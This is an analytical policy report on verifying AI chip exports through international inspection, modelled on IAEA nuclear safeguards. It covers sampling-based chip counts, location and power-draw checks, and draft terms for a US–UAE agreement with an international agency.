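Pax Silica, a US State Department-led group that works on the security of AI supply chains, is the closest thing to a wider framework. The UAE signed its declaration on 14 January 2026, joining Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. The group has no inspectors, and Singapore's membership did not stop BIS from adding it to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips ten months later.

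## What an outside inspector could check in an AI data centre

An inspector in an AI data centre could count chips much as American inspectors counted fuel elements in the 1960s. The easiest task is confirming that the declared chips exist and are in the right place. Finding out who is using them is harder, and estimating how much computing they have done is harder still. Establishing what the computing was for is the hardest, because the best evidence is the operator's own software and data.

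### Counting the chips

An inspection would begin with paperwork, as the AEC's did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a procedure in which the operator first sends its export licence, delivery records, a plan of its equipment racks and a list of serial numbers. At the site, the inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list. The paper rates such visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. It also points out that BIS knows how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are in the building now. BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports only from data centres approved under its 2024 rule.

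A sample can reveal a shortage without a full count. Suppose that an operator declares 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 350 of them are missing. If the inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, then approximately:

chance of noticing = 1 − (1 − missing ÷ declared)^(sample size) = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives an exact formula, which allows for the fact that inspectors would not check the same chip twice. It produces these results for the same stock:

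| Chips missing | Sample of 100 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| 350 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 760 | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row is roughly the number of H100s at which the American remote access rule of November 2026 applies. If each chip takes two minutes, two inspectors could check a sample of 300 in five hours. An international body could probably manage counts of this kind, since the IAEA already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University.

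The method is good at finding shortages that make up a large share of the declared stock, but it often misses smaller ones. If the operator declared 350,000 chips instead, the same 350 missing chips would be only 0.1 per cent of the stock, and a sample of 300 would have about a one in four chance of revealing the shortage.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors always notice when a chip they check for is missing. American prosecutors alleged in 2026 that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had smuggled servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. If inspectors recognised only half of such dummies, their chance of noticing the 350 missing chips would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. They can guard against this by having a chip switched on and checking its identity using a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

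The timing of inspections also matters, because servers are easy to move. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice inspections at random times. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having officials ask the owner to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. They think this would cause little disruption, since one study of 1,056 data-centre GPUs found that operators already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year.

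### Locating chips between visits

A chip can also help to show where it is. A server at a known location sends it a message, and the chip replies using its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location. The estimate is still rough because delays also depend on the route and how busy the network is, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

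This method is close to ready. Developers have tested a basic version on H100s, and Nvidia is building its own for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The operator reveals little beyond the location of its chips. But the check does not work while chips are in transit or in storage, and a determined operator could interfere with the delays.

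*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the main options and recommends these delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It warns that the checks have "significant shortcomings" and predicts that they would mainly produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

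Someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. On 24 Nvidia H200s, they matched 98.8 per cent of single readings to the right chip, and 100 per cent when they took the better of two readings. But each reading took about 2.9 seconds, and a variation of just 1 per cent in that time would make the location uncertain by about 2,900 kilometres of optical fibre. The method therefore needs very steady timing to locate a chip. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that the differences remain stable as a chip ages or changes temperature.

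### Identifying the users

An inspector could count all 35,000 chips in their racks and still miss a violation, because the operator could be renting half of them to a banned customer. The November rule restricts such rentals, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had called "a path of least resistance", but an inspector still has to find out who the customers are.

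No sensor can do that, so the evidence has to come from company records. The operator would collect each customer's registration, owners, directors and intended use, and check the names against lists of restricted companies. An auditor could check that the operator had done this properly. Banks and exporters already use similar procedures, but Avellar and Grunewald rate them only moderately effective because a customer can hide behind other companies. They rate comparing a customer's stated purpose with its known line of business as even less effective, because a front company could easily be set up to match.

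The operator would have to reveal commercially sensitive information, including its customer list and probably its billing records. Even complete records from one operator might not be enough, since a customer could spread its work across several. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Measuring how much computing was done

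An auditor could estimate a customer's total from the operator's logs:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

If 35,000 H100s each ran at 40 per cent of their peak of about 990 trillion operations a second, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 83 days. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training any model with more operations than that. At 20 per cent of peak, the same chips would need about 167 days, so the estimate depends heavily on the utilisation rate, which comes from the operator.

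An electricity meter outside the operator's control would provide independent evidence. However, electricity use does not convert precisely into operations, just as a reactor's heat output did not convert precisely into plutonium. The energy needed for an operation depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter can measure. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much undeclared computing this uncertainty could conceal. If the inspector knows how much electricity goes to cooling and other overheads, the limit is:

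hidden operations = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 100 units of work, each needing between 1.0 and 1.2 units of energy, and each unit of hidden work needs at least 0.8. An inspector relying on the meter could then miss up to 100 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 25 units of hidden work, if the chips had enough spare time to do it.

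From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case an inspector using the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chips' declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because chips process some number formats faster than others. It fell to 0.059 when the inspector had greater access, including the ability to rerun the declared work under observed conditions. For 35,000 chips, that would still leave room for the work of about 2,000. The calculation also assumes a perfect meter and that the declared work really took place.

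### Telling training from everyday use

Many proposed agreements would restrict the training of new models but allow companies to run existing ones. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while running a model leaves them unchanged. The two produce different patterns of activity, which an inspector could detect without seeing the software or data.

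Three studies have tried to identify AI workloads from measurements taken at different points. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the electricity supply of a whole data centre.

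| Test | Ordinary work | Hardest disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of training detected | 87% detected within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari have the broadest evidence, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their method costs almost nothing to run, but it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of permitted work as training. It also needs readings that the chips' owner cannot falsify, and the hardware to guarantee this does not yet exist.

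An external probe avoids that problem, but the inspectorate would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence at the site. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising the training slowed the work by 28 to 69 per cent.

A meter on the building's electricity supply would be much less intrusive. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough to detect this pattern. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest operator would set off about three false alarms a day, so they also combined the readings from a whole day, which cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1 per cent a day. The most successful way of disguising training still escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs,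 but in a small experiment it needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. Nobody has tried this detection method on a real data centre, where other equipment with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

The distinction between training a model and running it may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that companies increasingly improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it runs, which a rule about training would miss. The pattern of electricity use also does not reveal a model's purpose, so training a model to design medicines could look much the same as training one to design weapons.

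### Checking the work without exposing it

To find out what a program did, an inspector could run part of it again and compare the results. This used to be difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different equipment, where rounding errors add up in a different order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the results usually match exactly if the inspector knows the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the operator divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model's output with that of a trusted copy and allows small differences.

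Both methods require the model's weights and the inputs it received. The weights may be a company's most valuable secret, and the inputs may include customers' private data. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could usually count and weigh fuel without learning how to build the reactor.

With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. But *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system took about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model took to process the original text. Such systems also check a simplified version of the model, not the exact one the operator runs. Chips with built-in security features can certify their own calculations with much less extra computation, but then the inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

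The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes that rival governments install verification hardware in data centres and jointly check a separate facility where confidential comparisons can take place. According to the paper, they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to switch the chips off where the available methods are inadequate, and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

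### How chips differ from nuclear material

In some ways chips are easier to account for than uranium or plutonium. An inspector can count them exactly, whereas the IAEA's first rules had to allow for an error of 200 grams of plutonium between visits. Chips also come from only a few companies. As of 2023, Taiwan's TSMC made more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced semiconductors, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, so an inspectorate could start its list of chips at the factory.

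But a factory list would not show where the chips went. CSIS also reports an allegation that China's Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's computing capacity. Inspectors who visit only declared data centres would not find these chips, just as IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared nuclear work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images and suppliers' records to look for hidden sites, and checking building designs for concealed rooms, as the IAEA does.

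A trained model is harder to control than plutonium. When someone removes plutonium, less remains and the accounts may show the loss, but anyone with access to a model's file can copy it without anything going missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, like those that exposed North Korea's undeclared plutonium separation in 1992. Chips keep no comparable record of past work unless their designers add one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save copies of a model's weights at random moments during training, for inspectors to examine later. If a forbidden project used 5 per cent of the chips and one in ten of those chips had saved a copy, inspectors would need to sample about 600 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a copy.

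The IAEA's early rules tied the frequency of visits to a reactor's plutonium output. By the same logic, inspecting the 35,000 chips every three months would be too infrequent, because they could complete 10²⁶ operations in 83 days. The operator could also switch the chips from permitted to forbidden work within minutes, for a customer in another country who never took possession of them. Periodic visits could therefore support a rule about where chips are, but a rule about their use would need equipment that keeps monitoring between visits.

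## Whether AI monitoring rights could be transferred the same way

The United States has few inspection rights over AI chips that it could transfer to an international inspectorate, though such a body could count the chips and check where they are. Before the IAEA replaced American nuclear inspectors, each recipient government had agreed in writing to accept those inspectors. The published AI terms mostly bind companies rather than governments.

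The purpose of the American export rules is also a problem. Any member of the IAEA could support a promise of peaceful use in principle, but an international body that took over the export rules unchanged would be enforcing one member's restrictions on its rivals, and few other governments would want to pay for that.

### The nuclear conditions applied to AI

The IAEA had agreed inspection rules before every transfer of nuclear safeguards. No intergovernmental body has rules for inspecting data centres or inspectors to apply them. The IAEA took three and a half years from its founding to agree its first rules, which covered only reactors below 100 thermal megawatts. The first AI rules could be just as narrow and cover only the number and location of chips.

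The recipient also has to be better off accepting the transfer than refusing it. Japan replaced three countries' inspectors with one inspectorate, but the UAE deals mainly with one supplier, so it would gain less from such a change. India and Israel accepted inspection to get American supplies, whereas G42 and the Emirati government can already buy advanced chips without a licence. The UAE might still value a neutral inspectorate's reports that it had found no violations, because they would make it harder for a future American president to cut off supplies on suspicion. Saudi Arabia has more to gain, since its companies still need licences.

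The United States has more leverage over chips than it had over uranium, which was in glut by 1962. It and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). G42's licence-free status also expires on 6 April 2027, a renewal date like the ones that Turkey and Brazil faced. But the United States is using that date to make G42 become an American company, not to bring in an international inspector. Cutting off supply would also take longer to have an effect, because delivered chips go on working for years, whereas a reactor stops without new fuel.

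The stakes would be higher at the start than they were for nuclear safeguards. Most of the first plants that Japan opened to the IAEA were small research reactors, but the Gulf approvals cover up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips for each company. Governments could begin with a university's computing cluster instead, and the United States could open one of its own data centres to inspectors, as it did with the Brookhaven reactors in 1962.

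The three remaining conditions are acceptance by the rival power, a handover clause, and fallback rights. The Soviet Union stopped opposing the IAEA's rules in 1963, but China has not endorsed any inspection of AI chips. No published AI agreement has a handover clause, although two governments could add one in a paragraph. Fallback rights would also be easy to write, but they would be nearly useless at present because the United States has no publicly known inspection rights to fall back on.

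### From company conditions to government promises

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make a company's licence conditional on admitting international inspectors. This would need no treaty, but the host government could refuse the inspectors entry, and the condition would stop binding the company once it no longer needed licences. For a lasting transfer, the US and host governments would first have to turn the present terms into promises to each other.

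| Present term | Whom it binds | What the host government would have to promise |
|---|---|---|
| Security and reporting conditions of November 2025 | G42 and Humain | To report every American chip on its territory |
| Audits in the Emirati "Regulated Technology Environment" | Approved organisations | To admit named inspectors wherever the chips are |
| Customer checks under the remote access rule | Data centre operators | To make operators keep customer records and show them to inspectors |
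| Loss of licences after a breach | Companies | To accept that the supplier may stop deliveries to the whole country |

The unpublished US–UAE agreement may already contain some of these promises. If so, the governments would have to publish at least the inspection terms, since an international body could hardly apply rules its own members had not seen.

### A model three-party agreement

Suppose the United States and the UAE have made these promises and want an international agency to check that they are kept. The 1963 and 1968 trilateral agreements with Japan suggest what the three parties would need to put in writing.

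1. **Request.** Both governments ask the agency to check that American chips stay at declared sites, and that operators verify the identity of anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute. The rule does not name any country. The United States can go on enforcing its bans on Chinese customers separately, under its own law.
2. **Inventory.** The agency lists each chip by serial number. The two governments report a delivery within two weeks, and the agency has 30 days to say that it cannot monitor the chips. A chip comes off the list if it goes back to the United States, if an inspector sees it destroyed, or if it moves to another country where the agency works. The inventory leaves out trained models, which are too easy to copy.
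3. **Applicable rules.** An annex sets the number of visits, the notice and the size of the sample. For 35,000 chips, the sample might be 300. The agency's board can revise the annex every year, and a revision takes effect unless one of the parties objects within 90 days. Japan's 1963 agreement required the parties to accept each change first, which would be too slow for chips.
4. **Suspension of US rights.** The United States suspends its rights to inspect and audit the listed chips, and nothing else. It still decides what to sell, whether the UAE may resell it and when to stop deliveries.
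5. **Fallback.** American rights revive for any chip that the agency can no longer monitor, and the agency hands over its records of that chip. Japan's agreements allowed any party to leave on six months' notice. In that time, 35,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so a notice period of 30 days would be safer.
6. **Confidentiality.** Inspectors can see serial numbers and customer records, but not model weights or users' data. The supplier receives the inventory and the results of each count, including how many chips the inspectors looked for and how many they failed to find. This would answer the complaint of the General Accounting Office in the 1970s that the IAEA told suppliers too little to judge its work.
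7. **Cost.** A levy on each sale pays for the inspections. If a chip costs $40,000, a levy of 0.1 per cent on 35,000 chips raises $1.4 million. By Avellar and Grunewald's estimate, the servers for location checks alone would cost more than that each year, so the agency would need a higher levy, many more sales or contributions from its members.

The parties would also have to decide how long monitoring lasts. To avoid a gap like the one that threatened Tarapur in 1993, they could keep a chip on the inventory for as long as it works, even if the two governments fall out and deliveries stop.

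### Proposals for an international inspectorate

Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would have the agency control the development of advanced models, not take over existing export monitoring. O'Keefe's plan is the closest to the nuclear bargain. Member states would regulate their own advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and deny chips to states that stayed outside. An intergovernmental organisation would write common standards and send experts to check that members met them, and members would also review one another. O'Keefe does not expect states to let such a body regulate their AI companies directly.

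Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a stricter link to supply through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified how they regulate AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a vital role model because its combination of inspections, cameras, samples and satellite images makes violations detectable in practice. The IAEA's record supports this claim about detection in North Korea but not in Iraq.

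AI companies have also called for international oversight. In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). It later said that such a body should make it possible to slow the development of advanced AI when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The companies' support matters because they would be among the first to be inspected, but it requires little of them until a government proposes actual inspections.

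Critics doubt that the IAEA's methods would work on AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of material without being as capable as the people they inspect. AI inspectors would need that level of capability to judge what a model can do. An "IAEA for AI" might therefore copy the institution without the physical evidence that made it credible. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that such an agency was unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control.

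Both criticisms apply much more to models than to chips. An inspector can check a chip's serial number without understanding the model running on the chip, and chips, unlike models, are physical goods made by a handful of manufacturers. The criticisms are a good reason to limit a first agreement to hardware.

### Arguments for a transfer

A single inspectorate would apply the same standards everywhere. At present G42 and Humain each have their own unpublished conditions, and the next country to buy chips may get different ones. The United States could fix much of this alone by publishing standard terms, as it did in its nuclear agreements from 1956. But it would still be judging its own customers, and would have more reason than an international inspectorate to overlook problems in a country where American companies had invested billions.

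International inspection might also be easier for recipients to accept. The Smyth committee noticed a similar preference among newer states in 1962, and the Emirati ambassador's reference to oversight by both governments suggests that the UAE cares about equal standing. But if inspectors visited data centres in Abu Dhabi and never in Virginia, recipients could reasonably call the system discriminatory, as India did of nuclear safeguards. O'Keefe's plan partly avoids this problem because every member, including the United States, would have to meet the standards at home.

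Common rules would also keep the suppliers that accept them from competing to offer lighter inspections, as Sterling Cole argued in 1962. Such competition is less of a danger now than it was for uranium, because so few countries make advanced chips. The small number of suppliers is also the best argument for acting early, since common rules will be harder to agree on once more suppliers are competing for buyers.

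### Arguments against

The United States would lose information, as it did when it transferred nuclear inspections, and that loss would matter more for AI. American officials want to know who is renting the chips, but an inspectorate would have to keep that confidential. The model agreement would give them the results of each count but not the names of customers. They could still demand names from exporters and American cloud companies under US rules, so they would lose the most information about the customers of foreign operators such as G42.

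Leverage is less of a problem, because the United States would keep control of supply. But if an inspectorate had just reported that every chip was in place, Washington would find it harder to justify stopping deliveries for some other reason, which is an advantage for the recipient.

American companies would worry about trade secrets at least as much as foreign companies would. Eight American companies are approved recipients in the UAE, so international inspectors there could be inspecting American-owned data centres. Rules like the IAEA's on choosing inspectors and protecting secrets should be enough for counting chips, which exposes serial numbers and the building's layout. They would not be enough for checking what the chips compute, since that can require access to the model itself.

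O'Keefe concedes that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop and that nobody knows how well chip inspection methods would work against a well-funded adversary. The IAEA started anyway, with rules that covered small reactors and allowed large errors. An AI agency could do the same if its members accepted that early inspections would detect missing chips but overlook many other things.

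Technical change is a more serious obstacle. The threshold in the remote access rule is equal to about 760 H100s. If a new chip is three times as fast, the same threshold falls to:

760 ÷ 3 ≈ 250 chips

Unless someone revises the figure, inspectors will spend more and more of their time on small operators. The IAEA's Board took three years to extend its first rules to large reactors, and new generations of chips arrive much faster. Revising the figure every year would help, but it would also give each government a regular chance to object. A rule about where chips are would need revising much less often than one about how much computing a customer may use.

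### China as supplier and possible party

A chip supplier outside the inspection system could undo it. China is developing its own AI chips, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that it had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it may buy under licence. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As a member of the government that restricts the sales, he had reason to play down China's progress. If Chinese companies begin to export large numbers of good chips without requiring inspections, governments that dislike inspections will be able to buy from them instead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is also courting other countries with open-source AI.

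The United States transferred its inspections to the IAEA even though the Soviet Union supplied reactors to Egypt and other countries without inspection. A group of Western suppliers could likewise begin without China while their lead lasts, but the arrangement would become much less useful if China caught up.

China might conceivably join a monitoring agency, but not one that exists to keep chips from Chinese companies. The IAEA's rules had posed no such threat to the Soviet Union. An agreement that could attract China would have to limit American and Chinese developers equally, for example by capping the largest training runs, and both countries would have to open their data centres to inspectors. That would be closer to arms control than to a handover of American export monitoring. Chinese officials have called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according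 to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but talks do not commit China to admitting inspectors.

### Congress and the two kinds of deal

Congress has a formal role in nuclear cooperation agreements that it lacks in AI chip deals. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the president to send Congress the full text of an agreement and an unclassified statement of how it meets nine conditions. These include IAEA safeguards on all the recipient's peaceful nuclear activities, permanent safeguards on American supplies, and an American right to demand the supplies back if the recipient conducts a nuclear test. Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, which takes effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it.

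Since the president can veto the resolution, opponents would normally need two-thirds of both chambers to stop an agreement. The procedure does more to make the terms public and set minimum standards than to block agreements. The dispute over Tarapur's fuel showed the problem with letting Congress add conditions later.

No comparable procedure covers the Gulf chip deals. The Commerce Department can grant licences, or remove the need for them, as it did for the UAE in July 2026, without submitting an agreement for review. Nuclear law has a similar exception for goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. According to Kerr and Nikitin, these goods need no cooperation agreement, and the Commerce Department controls their export. AI chips have mostly ordinary uses, which helps explain why they fall under the same kind of control.

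Congress can still change the rules by passing laws such as the proposed Chip Security Act. It could also require the president to submit large chip deals for review, with published monitoring terms and a clause on international inspection. A recipient would then have better evidence that the terms would outlast one administration, but would also have to worry that Congress might rewrite them.

### What governments are discussing

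None of the main international initiatives includes the power to inspect a data centre. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to inspection, but they concern how developers manage risks, not where chips are, and the announcement gives nobody a right of entry. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

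Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. American support looks doubtful. In September Trump told the United Nations that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The Trump administration is more willing to talk to China directly. That same month the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had not made clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. In November, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always be involved in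 military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Government AI institutes have cooperated since November 2024 in a network that includes Britain, Japan, Singapore, the European Union and the United States, but not China. They compare methods and test models together. Members take part voluntarily, and the network cannot demand access to a company's models or data centres. The network could still help write the technical annex of an inspection agreement, much as experts from seven countries drafted most of the IAEA's first rules in 1960.

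Governments may not want such an agreement until something goes wrong. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) therefore recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks that states could adopt quickly in a crisis. As a smaller step, the United States and the UAE could agree before G42's status expires in April to consult on international inspection if a suitable body ever exists, as the parties to the early nuclear agreements did.
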